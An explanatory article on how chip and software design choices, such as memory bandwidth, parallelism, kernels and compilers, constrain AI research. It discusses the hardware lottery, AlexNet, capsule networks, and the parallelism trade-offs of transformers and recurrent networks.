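# How hardware and software design choices constrain the pace of AI progress

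## What limits the speed of an AI program

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a page of text, into an output by doing arithmetic on very large tables of numbers. Developers train a network by running it on examples and adjusting its numbers, then run the finished network to answer users. Both stages take so much arithmetic that developers use parallel hardware, chips that do thousands of operations at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first built to draw images. Google makes its own parallel chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Researchers usually write their programs in Python, and several layers of software translate them into instructions for the chips.

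Chip and software designers had to decide what to make fast, what to leave slow, and how much of the machine to show programmers. Those decisions affect how quickly AI research moves, though how strongly is disputed. Judging any particular case requires knowing what a chip spends its time on. Matrix multiplication is the natural operation to look at because it makes up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network.

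### One multiplication, a trillion operations

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. In a typical layer of a neural network, one matrix holds the inputs, with a row for each word or fragment of an image, and another holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To compute each number in their product, the chip multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adds up the results. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix therefore takes about 2 × M × N × K operations, the count that NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* uses. For two square matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, that comes to 1.1 trillion operations.

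Engineers call one such operation on decimal numbers a FLOP (floating-point operation). FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second, and "compute" means the total number of FLOP that a job uses or a laboratory has available. A single arithmetic unit that did one multiplication and one addition at every tick of a 1.41 GHz clock would need six and a half minutes to multiply the two matrices.

None of the 67 million numbers in that product depends on any other, so a chip can work on as many of them at once as it has units. An ordinary processor (CPU) has relatively few cores and spends much of its area on getting through one sequence of instructions quickly. GPU designers spend the area on more arithmetic units. The H100, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA (2022) announced with 132 multiprocessors of 128 ordinary units each, has 16,896 of them. (Its successor, the B200, has 148 multiprocessors, according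 to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*.)

Each H100 multiprocessor also contains four tensor cores, matrix units that multiply two small blocks of numbers (4 × 4, for example) and add the result to a running total. At launch, NVIDIA estimated that the tensor cores would reach 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the format developers use for much of their training, and that the ordinary units would reach 120 trillion. Adding two tables entry by entry is not a matrix multiplication, so it runs on the ordinary units, at about an eighth of the arithmetic rate.

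NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit work on the tensor cores, but that figure holds only for matrices with zeros in a set pattern. For other matrices, the peak is half as high, 989 trillion or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the example multiplication takes 1.1 milliseconds. Real programs on an H100 usually reach at most 80 to 85% of the claimed peak, according to *All About Rooflines*, a 2025 textbook chapter by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

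### Getting the numbers to the arithmetic units

The H100 keeps most of its data in 80 GB of memory that sits beside the processor and can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic units can process data much faster than that. The memory on the chip itself is much faster but far smaller, with a 50 MB cache that all the multiprocessors share and 256 KB inside each one. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so even one of the two example matrices takes 134 MB and does not fit in the cache.

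If a program fetched two numbers from the slow memory for every multiplication, it would move 2.2 trillion bytes. That would take about two thirds of a second, some 600 times longer than the arithmetic. Real programs avoid this by cutting the product into tiles of, say, 256 × 128 numbers and giving each tile to one multiprocessor. At each step, the multiprocessor loads 256 numbers from one matrix and 128 from the other, and it can do 32,768 multiplications with those 384 numbers. Neighboring tiles use many of the same numbers, which the shared cache can supply. In the ideal case, each of the three matrices moves between the slow memory and the chip only once, for a total of 403 MB, which takes 0.12 milliseconds.

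Memory limits a chip's speed through both its bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move per second, and its latency, the delay before a particular number arrives. Memory cells take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while transistors switch in less than one, as SemiAnalysis points out. GPU designers mostly hide this delay rather than shorten it. Each multiprocessor holds many threads (separate strands of work) and switches to another when one has to wait for data. With a delay of 50 nanoseconds, an H100 needs about 170,000 bytes in transit at any moment to use its full bandwidth.

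This only works if there is enough independent work to switch to. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives an extreme case: a single thread reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them. Very little data moves, yet nearly the whole chip is idle. A long chain of steps that each depend on the result of the one before has the same problem, and extra arithmetic units don't speed it up.

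Even a large multiplication can fit the chip badly. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has 108 multiprocessors. NVIDIA timed a product that divided into exactly 108 tiles, then widened one matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544. That made 117 tiles, nine of which had to wait for a second round, and the running time roughly doubled. (The test forced one tile size; NVIDIA's software can normally pick another.)

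### The roofline model

Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it moves. This ratio, in FLOP per byte, is the program's arithmetic intensity. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, built a simple model on it (they preferred the term "operational intensity"), and ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, still teaches the same formula:

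attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The arithmetic takes at least (FLOP ÷ peak speed) seconds, and moving the data takes at least (bytes ÷ bandwidth) seconds. If the chip does both at the same time, the running time is the longer of the two. Dividing the number of FLOP by the running time gives the formula for attainable speed. A plot of attainable speed against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat, like a roofline, hence the name.

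The corner of the roof lies where the two limits are equal. For a chip with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s, that is 10¹⁵ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²), or about 300 FLOP per byte. A program below that figure leaves arithmetic units waiting for data, and how long they wait varies enormously from one operation to the next:

| Operation (16-bit numbers) | FLOP per byte | Ceiling, trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
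| 8,192 × 8,192 matrix times another of the same size | 2,730 | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same matrix times one with 128 columns | 124 | 416 | 42% |
| The same matrix times a single column | about 1 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Adding two arrays | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.06% |

To add two arrays of 16-bit numbers, the chip reads two numbers and writes one for each addition, so it moves six bytes per FLOP. The ordinary units that do the additions have a lower peak speed, but the operation comes nowhere near even that. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* calculates that the same operation moves twelve bytes per FLOP in 32-bit format, so the choice of number format also affects how much bandwidth a program needs.

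The middle rows show why developers process inputs in batches. Fetching a weight matrix takes the same time whether the chip applies it to one input or to hundreds, so the intensity is roughly equal to the number of inputs, as long as the batch is small compared with the matrix. About 300 inputs at a time are enough to keep an H100 busy.

A program whose intensity is below the corner gains nothing from a chip with more arithmetic units. Williams and colleagues showed this with two AMD processors that fit the same socket. The newer one had just over four times the peak FLOP/s and the same peak memory bandwidth, so the corner moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth limited a program with an intensity of 1 to the same maximum speed on both.

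The model gives an upper limit on speed, and programs can run well below it because of latency or because they read the same data several times. The model also assumes that a chip can move data and calculate at the same time. If the chip cannot overlap them at all, the total time is the sum of the time spent on each, which is at most double the model's estimate.

### Amdahl's law

A whole program consists of many operations, and a faster matrix multiplication leaves the others as slow as they were. The rule for this goes back to Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. In its usual form it reads

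S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original running time that an improvement affects, s is the factor by which that share gets faster, and S is the speedup of the whole job. Take a job that is 95% parallel, so that p = 0.95. If the parallel part runs 10 times faster, the job runs 6.9 times faster; at 100 times the figure is 16.8, and at 1,000 times it is 19.6. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/0.05. No quantity of parallel hardware can make this job more than 20 times faster.

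Speeding up part of a GPU's work speeds up the whole program by a smaller factor. In a talk on tensor cores, NVIDIA showed a small image network whose arithmetic-heavy layers ran six times as fast, while the whole network ran less than twice as fast. By Amdahl's formula, those layers must have taken less than 60% of the network's original running time.

Operations other than matrix multiplication can involve little arithmetic and still take a long time. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (He, 2022) cites measurements on BERT, a language model from Google. In BERT, these operations made up 0.2% of the FLOP but ran at 1/250 to 1/700 of the rate of matrix multiplication, so they took at least a third of the time.

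Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people who get a bigger machine often give it a bigger job. Suppose the serial part of a job takes 5 minutes and the parallel part takes 95. With a thousand times as many processors, a user could finish the job in a little over 5 minutes, or do a thousand times as much parallel work in the original 100 minutes. In the second case, the serial part still takes only 5% of the time. AI developers have mostly chosen to do more work, so the law has limited the size of their models less than how quickly they can finish a given piece of work.

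### From a line of Python to the chip's instructions

In Python, the example multiplication is one short line, `C = A @ B`. It does not specify where the matrices are stored, their number format, or which chip will do the work. PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks, handles those details. In He's description of a simple addition, Python first looks up what the operator means for this kind of object. PyTorch then checks the number format, the device, and whether it must keep a record for training. It uses this information to select and launch a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, without the researcher needing to know that kernels exist.

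For matrix multiplication, the kernel usually comes from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which chooses among several tile sizes by a rule of thumb. The Python programmer doesn't have to deal with tiles, threads or tensor cores. Programmers who write their own kernels often use CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++. NVIDIA's tools translate CUDA into an intermediate language, PTX, and then into SASS, machine instructions that differ between generations of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* reports that a group of 128 threads issues a matrix instruction together on the H100's generation, while a single thread does it on the B200's. Programmers therefore have to write new kernels to get a new chip's full speed, but the line of Python that calls them doesn't change.

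Developers can also put a compiler between the framework and the kernels. By default, PyTorch runs operations one at a time, with no information about later ones, so if a program takes the cosine of an array twice, the GPU writes the intermediate result to slow memory and then reads it back. A compiler can combine both steps into one kernel, which is called fusion. This halves the memory traffic and, because that traffic is the limit here, roughly doubles the speed. Using PyTorch's compiler takes one added line of code, and the host who introduced He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* put the speedup at two to four times.

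The software layers also take time. In one measurement, PyTorch ran 280,000 tiny operations a second, or one every 3.6 microseconds. This overhead barely slows a matrix multiplication that takes 1.1 milliseconds, because PyTorch queues the next operations while the GPU is still working. But multiplying two matrices with 256 rows and columns each takes only 0.03 microseconds of arithmetic at peak speed, so the GPU is mostly idle until the software sends the next operation.

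### Four ways to slow progress

Design choices affect which ideas researchers try. An idea built from large matrix multiplications runs fast from the first day because others have already tuned the kernels it needs. An idea built from small or irregular steps may run at a hundredth of that speed and look worse than it is. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, calls this the hardware lottery. In the JAX textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, Austin and colleagues write that promising designs "routinely fail" because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody puts in the work to make them do so. This is their judgment as experienced engineers, not a count, which would be hard to make.

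A program's speed also depends on its utilization, the share of the chip's rated speed that it achieves. According to the same textbook, a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily deliver a tenth of that if it spends its time moving data. The laboratory still gets its result, but uses ten times as much chip time as it would at the rated speed.

The size of a single training run is also limited by the need for chips that share a job to exchange results. Austin and colleagues give the example of multiplying 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on two TPUs, each of which does 197 trillion FLOP/s and sends 45 GB/s to the other. The arithmetic would take 2.8 milliseconds and the exchange 3.0, so the network would already limit the speed. Developers can instead give each chip more data per step, but this helps only up to the critical batch size, beyond which more data hardly reduces the number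 of steps.

Finally, design choices affect how many experiments a laboratory can do. With a fixed number of chips, halving the chip time of each experiment allows twice as many experiments, if researchers can prepare and interpret them fast enough. Amdahl's law also applies when part of the work is done by people: if an experiment takes ten hours of a researcher's work and then ten hours on the chips, doubling the chips' speed shortens the cycle from twenty hours to fifteen.

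## Neural networks before and after graphics processors

Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes ideas as winning a lottery when they succeed because they fit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Its main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks, which have many layers.

Researchers had most of the methods needed for deep networks by the end of the 1980s. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and therefore how to adjust it. Hooker dates it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image so that the same weights can detect an edge wherever it appears. But deep networks were not widely accepted until the 2010s.

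Hooker blames this delay largely on CPUs. In her account, matrix multiplication used up their memory bandwidth, which made it impossible to train networks with many layers. Bandwidth is only part of the explanation, since a program can cut memory traffic by tiling on a CPU just as on a GPU. CPUs also had few arithmetic units. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but every new version needed custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Software was also a problem. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules, while neural network researchers mostly had to write their own code in languages such as C++.

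Her warning about the present follows from the economics of chips. When she wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if it was used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore optimize for methods that customers already use. Each generation of chips makes those methods cheaper to run, and anyone who tries something else falls further behind.

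### Gaming cards and a thousand machines

GPUs were made for video games, so players had already paid for their development. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a GeForce GTX 280, a card with 240 cores and 1 GB of memory, to train deep belief networks. These are an early type of deep network that learns one layer at a time from unlabeled examples. The published networks they looked at had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, partly because training took so long, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million.

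They compared the card with a dual-core CPU running a well-optimized matrix library. The card was 12 to 72 times faster, with the largest gains on the largest layers. For a model with 45 million weights, the card processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. At those rates, 50 million examples would take about a day on the card and over seven weeks on the CPU.

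The speedup required redesigning the program. Copying data between main memory and the GPU could take far longer than the arithmetic, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the GPU and sent it the examples in large batches. They also tried a network that divided the image into overlapping patches, each with its own small weight matrix. This network ran only about 10 times faster on the GPU than on the CPU, a much smaller speedup than some other designs got, because small matrices give a GPU less to do at once.

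In 2012, a team at Google trained a network with over a billion weights on still images from YouTube videos. Training took a few days on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines, without GPUs. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three servers, each with four gaming GPUs. (Hooker gives the total as four GPUs, but Coates and colleagues reported twelve.) They also trained a network of 11 billion weights on 16 servers.

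CPUs could train a very large network if someone was willing to pay for a thousand machines. Coates and colleagues thought that most researchers in the field couldn't afford this. GPUs removed that cost barrier, which changed who could do the experiment.

The GPU version was also a slightly different network. In Google's design, each neuron took input from a small patch of the image, so most of the weight matrix was zeros. Coates and colleagues' first code for this design reached 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks, with every neuron in a block taking input from the same patch. This turned the calculation into many smaller matrix multiplications without the zeros, and the main kernels reached 700 to 890 billion FLOP/s.

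### AlexNet

The result that persuaded the field to adopt neural networks needed much less equipment. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labeled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a CNN now known as AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. They trained it on two GTX 580 gaming cards in five to six days.

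The competition counted an answer as wrong if the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of only about 18%.

The network was too big for the 3 GB of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. They wrote that the main limits on the network's size were GPU memory and how long they were willing to train it.

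### What else had changed by 2012

The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* says that the older ideas had lacked large datasets as well as powerful computers. ImageNet, one such dataset, was far larger than earlier collections of labeled photographs.

AlexNet also used two fairly recent techniques. One was a simpler activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a test, a smaller network using this function reached a given error about six times faster than one using the older S-shaped function. The other technique was dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step to keep the network from memorizing its examples. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it suited people with computing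 power to spare.

The dates also suggest that chips were not the only constraint. Hooker cites researchers who ran neural networks on GPUs in 2004 and 2006, so suitable hardware was on sale six to eight years before AlexNet. But the dataset and the new techniques would have been hard to exploit without GPUs. Training AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days. If a dual-core CPU was 10 to 70 times slower, as in Raina and colleagues' tests, one training run would have taken between four months and two years. Those tests used different cards and networks, so this is only a rough estimate, but runs that long would have made it impractical to refine a design.

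How much of the delay came from using the wrong kind of chip, and how much from chips of every kind being too slow? According to Hooker, microprocessor performance improved about a thousandfold from 1980 to 2010, or doubled every three years. At that rate, CPUs took 11 to 19 years to become 12 to 72 times faster, so a parallel chip with that advantage in 1989 would have matched a CPU from somewhere between 2000 and 2008. It would have helped LeCun greatly but still been much slower than the cards that trained AlexNet.

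Hooker's account allows for other causes. She borrows the "Anna Karenina principle", by which a venture succeeds only if nothing essential is missing. Neural networks lacked labeled photographs as well as suitable hardware, so the availability of datasets could explain much of the same history.

### Capsule networks

Hooker's present-day example is capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017 to fix a weakness of CNNs. A CNN usually discards some information about where each feature is, so it may classify a picture as a face even when the eyes and mouth are in the wrong places.

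A capsule is a group of neurons that together describe one thing, such as a nose, including its position and angle. It multiplies this description by learned matrices to predict the position and angle of each larger object that the nose might belong to. If the capsules for the nose, eyes and mouth all predict the same face, the network strengthens their connections to the capsule for that face. It then repeats the comparison several times, a procedure known as routing by agreement. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte et al., 2022) cites early experiments in which capsule networks recognized overlapping digits considerably better than CNNs. They also handled new viewpoints better than CNNs of a similar size.

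*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes how poorly existing software supported such a design. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, their capsule model needed about a quarter as many FLOP as their CNN and had a sixteenth as many weights. Yet it ran significantly slower in both PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. The capsule model must therefore have achieved less than about a quarter of the CNN's FLOP/s on the chip.

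An ordinary convolution moves a filter across an image, multiplying single numbers and adding up the results. In a capsule convolution, each of those numbers becomes a small matrix, and the standard libraries had no kernel for that. The best option in either framework was to rearrange the data until the existing kernels could handle it. This meant copying and storing about a hundred times more data than necessary, according to Adrian Colyer's 2019 summary of the paper. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) also uses extra memory to gain parallelism, copying the prepared input once for every output channel.

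Barham and Isard had mixed results with compilers that write new kernels automatically. For an ordinary convolution, the code was still slower by a factor of eight after an hour's search. For the capsule operation, a compiler called Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a kernel faster than their hand-tuned CUDA code. But a full program has many kernels, and a researcher who changes the design may have to start the search again. Fast kernels also need their data in a particular order in memory, so a program that combines them can lose time reordering data between steps.

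This suggests that much of the problem lay in software, since the same GPU could run the capsule operation quickly once it had a good kernel. A kernel costs much less to produce than a chip, a difference that is easy to miss because Hooker's term covers both hardware and software.

Routing was slow too, and a missing kernel was not the only reason. *CapsAcc* (2018) reports that the final layer of a capsule network, which does the routing, took about ten times as long on a GPU as the earlier layers. It attributes this to the arithmetic of "squashing", a step that rescales each capsule's output. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) instead attributes the slowness to memory traffic and to threads that had to wait for one another. The second explanation has better support because it draws on a profiler that recorded what the GPU's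 units were doing, whereas *CapsAcc* timed each step, which shows where the time went but not why. The intermediate results of routing were too big for the chip's fast memory, so the GPU had to reload them on every round. A better kernel can reduce this reloading, but the rounds still have to run in order.

Slow software can end a line of research without anyone showing that the idea is wrong. If a new design runs at an eighth of the speed of the old one, its inventor can test only one variant in the time a rival tests eight, or must test all eight on much smaller networks. The published results look worse, fewer people take up the idea, and nobody has a reason to write the kernels that would make it faster. *Flashlight* (2022), which introduces a library for building new frameworks, warns that researchers may dismiss unusual approaches as computationally infeasible when the limit is in current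 software.

### A delayed idea or a weak one?

Being slow on a GPU doesn't make an idea good, of course. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that the methods which make the best use of growing compute win in the long run. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind spell out what this implies for Hooker's argument in a post on Computer Architecture Today. If Sutton is right, deep learning won fairly, because it kept improving as people gave it bigger machines. A common platform also means that everyone benefits from each improvement to it. (Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg themselves worry that the field may be overlooking methods that need a different kind of chip.)

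Sutton's point is about compute in general, but any actual chip is much better at some calculations than others. A method can improve steadily with every extra FLOP and still lose if it can use only a hundredth of the chip's FLOP/s. It would help to compare new methods with old ones both at equal FLOP and at equal time on the chip. A method that loses both comparisons is probably weak, but one that wins on FLOP and loses on time may just be poorly suited to existing hardware and software.

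A FLOP count can still make a method look better than it is, because slow memory and long chains of dependent steps would hold the method back on any chip that engineers know how to build. A method with high arithmetic intensity would have an advantage on many possible machines, so the success on GPUs that comes from this is due to merit rather than luck.

The most direct way to test whether hardware or software is holding back an idea is to remove the obstacle and see what happens. When researchers moved neural networks to GPUs and made them larger, error rates fell. Capsule networks have had a partial test, with less encouraging results. Several research groups have published faster routing methods, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2022 that the number of capsule network papers per year had leveled off after rapid early growth. The number at leading conferences was still rising,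 and they thought the difficulty of getting started might be holding other researchers back.

Capsule networks also had at least one fault that better hardware could not fix. *Limitation of capsule networks* (2019) proves that the standard routing methods restrict what a network can express, and shows that this hampers the training of deep ones. The paper's fix adds very few weights. Still, a researcher who saw a deep capsule network train badly in 2018 could have blamed the GPU for a problem caused by the routing method. Barham and Isard established that experimenting with capsules took more resources than necessary. Showing that the field had lost something valuable would require training well-optimized capsule networks on large sets of photographs and finding that their advantage over CNNs held or grew with size.

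Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. History is also a biased sample, because people remember neural networks for their eventual success but cannot tell a good idea that never had suitable hardware from a bad one.

More recent papers have extended the argument without running such a test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could sideline other approaches, such as text diffusion. That example is debatable, because a diffusion model refines many words at once instead of writing them one by one, which gives a parallel chip plenty to do. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) claims more modestly that the hardware lottery doesn't prove the alternatives to the transformer were better, but that it did affect which designs became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research.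 The transformer was among the designs that GPUs made cheap, because it consists largely of big matrix multiplications.

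## Transformers and recurrent networks: parallel training, sequential generation

Until 2017, the leading programs for translating and predicting text were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as a running summary of what it has read. In a simple RNN, each token updates the state by the rule

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

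where x_t is the list of numbers that represents token t, h_t is the state after reading it, W and U are weight matrices, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1.

During training the whole text is available in advance, so a chip can compute U x_t for every token in one matrix multiplication. It cannot do the same for W h_{t−1}, because that term depends on the previous token's state. The chip has to compute the states one after another. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a text of n tokens therefore takes n dependent steps, which parallel hardware cannot do at the same time.

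Suppose W has 8,192 rows and columns, like the matrices in the earlier example. At each step an H100 multiplies W by a single column, so it spends nearly all its time fetching 134 MB of weights, which takes 40 microseconds. Processing a text of 8,192 tokens therefore takes a third of a second. If all the states were available at once, the chip could do the same arithmetic by multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, which would take 1.1 milliseconds and be 300 times faster.

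Developers can fill the chip by training on a batch of several hundred texts, but this doesn't shorten the chain of steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) also points out that memory limits how many long texts fit in a batch. The method scales badly to many chips. With 300 texts of 8,192 tokens on each of a thousand chips, every training step would cover 2.5 billion tokens, whereas developers typically use millions or tens of millions. Most of the extra data would probably exceed the critical batch size.

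### Attention at every position

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which has no hidden state. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens and turns the match scores into shares that add up to 1, a step called softmax. The output for that token is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V gives

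Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of each key. No row of the result depends on another row of the same layer, so the chip computes all positions together, mostly by matrix multiplication. Each layer still needs the output of the one below, but the number of layers is the same however long the text is.

A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The transformer therefore sets the match scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a share of zero. With this mask, a single pass over a text of 8,192 tokens produces a prediction at every position, and the training program can check each one against the token that follows.

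Vaswani and colleagues compared the new layer with the alternatives in a table, where n is the number of tokens, d is how many numbers represent each token, and k is the width of a convolution filter. The entries show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Layer type | Arithmetic per layer | Sequential operations | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
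| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k · n · d² | constant | logₖ(n) |
| Self-attention among r neighbors | r · n · d | constant | n/r |

By these formulas, attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence only if the text has fewer than d tokens. The original transformer had d = 512, so at 8,192 tokens its attention would do 16 times as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer. On a chip with thousands of arithmetic units, removing the chain of steps is usually worth the extra arithmetic.

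The last column shows an advantage that transformers have on any chip. In an RNN, a signal between two distant words has to persist through every step in between, which makes connections between them hard to learn, whereas attention links them directly. The transformer therefore succeeded partly for reasons that don't depend on hardware, but hardware influenced even small details of its design. Vaswani and colleagues noted that another way of comparing queries and keys had similar theoretical complexity, but that theirs ran much faster because it could use highly optimized matrix multiplication code.

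The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, where the best earlier score was 26.4.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

An RNN needs more sequential steps to process a longer text, but a transformer does not. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out how this limits what a transformer can compute. They modeled a transformer as a circuit of simple gates, each of which checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. As the input grows, the circuit's depth stays fixed and its size grows only polynomially. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

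If some widely believed but unproven conjectures are true, solving a system of linear equations exactly is outside TC⁰, so a transformer that answers in one pass cannot do it for inputs of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to parallelize as the transformer will have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the proof that one-pass transformers are in TC⁰ to cover arithmetic far more precise than real models use.

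A simpler example is the shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps five cups and the player has to say where the ball ends up. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking five or more objects through such swaps is as hard as any other problem in its family. A parallel machine can work out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. A network with a fixed number of layers can't complete enough rounds if the sequence of swaps is long enough.

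However, the sequence may have to be very long before a transformer must fail. A million swaps take only 20 rounds of pairing, so the theorem does not rule out an 80-layer transformer tracking them. Trained transformers fail on much shorter sequences. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Olmo Hybrid* that a transformer's accuracy at this kind of tracking dropped quickly as the number of updates rose, while a recurrent network's stayed nearly perfect. Part of the weakness must therefore come from training rather than from limits on what the layers can express.

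For some problems, nobody knows a shortcut like pairing. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Predicting a cell's value a thousand steps later apparently requires computing the steps in between. Working out the output of a large circuit of logic gates is similar, because each gate's output depends on the results of earlier ones. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems inherently serial, meaning that a network of polynomial width can solve them only if its depth grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the input size. They argue that reasoning, planning and physical simulation all contain problems of this kind, so adding parallel computation alone will not be enough.

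The hypothesis is harder to establish for everyday tasks than for Rule 110. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case, and that a parallel method may solve most practical instances or give a good enough approximation. They cite a test in which a humanoid robot learned to move better with a network twice as deep than with one sixteen times as wide. This result fits the hypothesis, but depth can also help for other reasons, such as making learning easier.

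### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof does not cover a transformer that takes its own output as input, as language models normally do when generating text. A model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering runs through all its layers again for each new token, so the first layer can use what the last layer computed for the previous token.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes out T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out intermediate steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

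The problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on the number of steps it takes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little. A number proportional to the length itself is enough for the shell game, and a polynomial number is enough for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. But they warned that so many passes through a large model would probably be intractable in practice.

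These proofs establish that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, but there is also evidence from working models. Liu and colleagues cite Aggarwal and Welleck's tests on four mathematics benchmarks, in which one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. A parallel chip can generate the shorter chains simultaneously but has to generate the long one token by token.

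### The time to write one token

A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 GB. To generate each token, a GPU has to read all the weights from memory, which takes 8.75 milliseconds at 8 TB/s, about the bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200. One user can therefore get at most 114 tokens a second. The arithmetic for a token is about two FLOP per weight, or 140 billion FLOP, which takes only 0.14 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

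A model can read a question much faster than it can write an answer, because it already has all the question's tokens and can process them together. At that speed, the chip needs about a second to read 8,000 tokens and at least 70 seconds to write the same number.

Companies that serve models keep the arithmetic units busy by generating answers for many users at once. One reading of the weights can then produce a token for each of 60 users, which raises the total to nearly 7,000 tokens a second, though each user still gets no more than 114. Splitting the weights across eight GPUs raises each user's limit to 914, since each GPU reads only its own share. Real systems stay below that because the GPUs have to exchange results in every layer.

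Long texts make batching harder. To avoid recomputing old keys and values for every new token, the model stores them in a KV cache. Merrill and colleagues calculate that an attention layer of a common type needs 128 MiB of cache for 32,000 tokens. A model with 80 such layers would store almost 11 GB for each user. Sixty users would need over 600 GB, which is more than a single GPU holds. The chip also has to read each user's cache separately, whereas it can read the weights once for the whole batch.

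Slow generation also delays reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make good answers more likely. More GPUs can produce more answers at a time, but they do little to shorten the wait for the longest one. At 114 tokens a second, an answer of 32,000 tokens takes 4.7 minutes, so a thousand rounds would take more than three days even if everything else were instantaneous.

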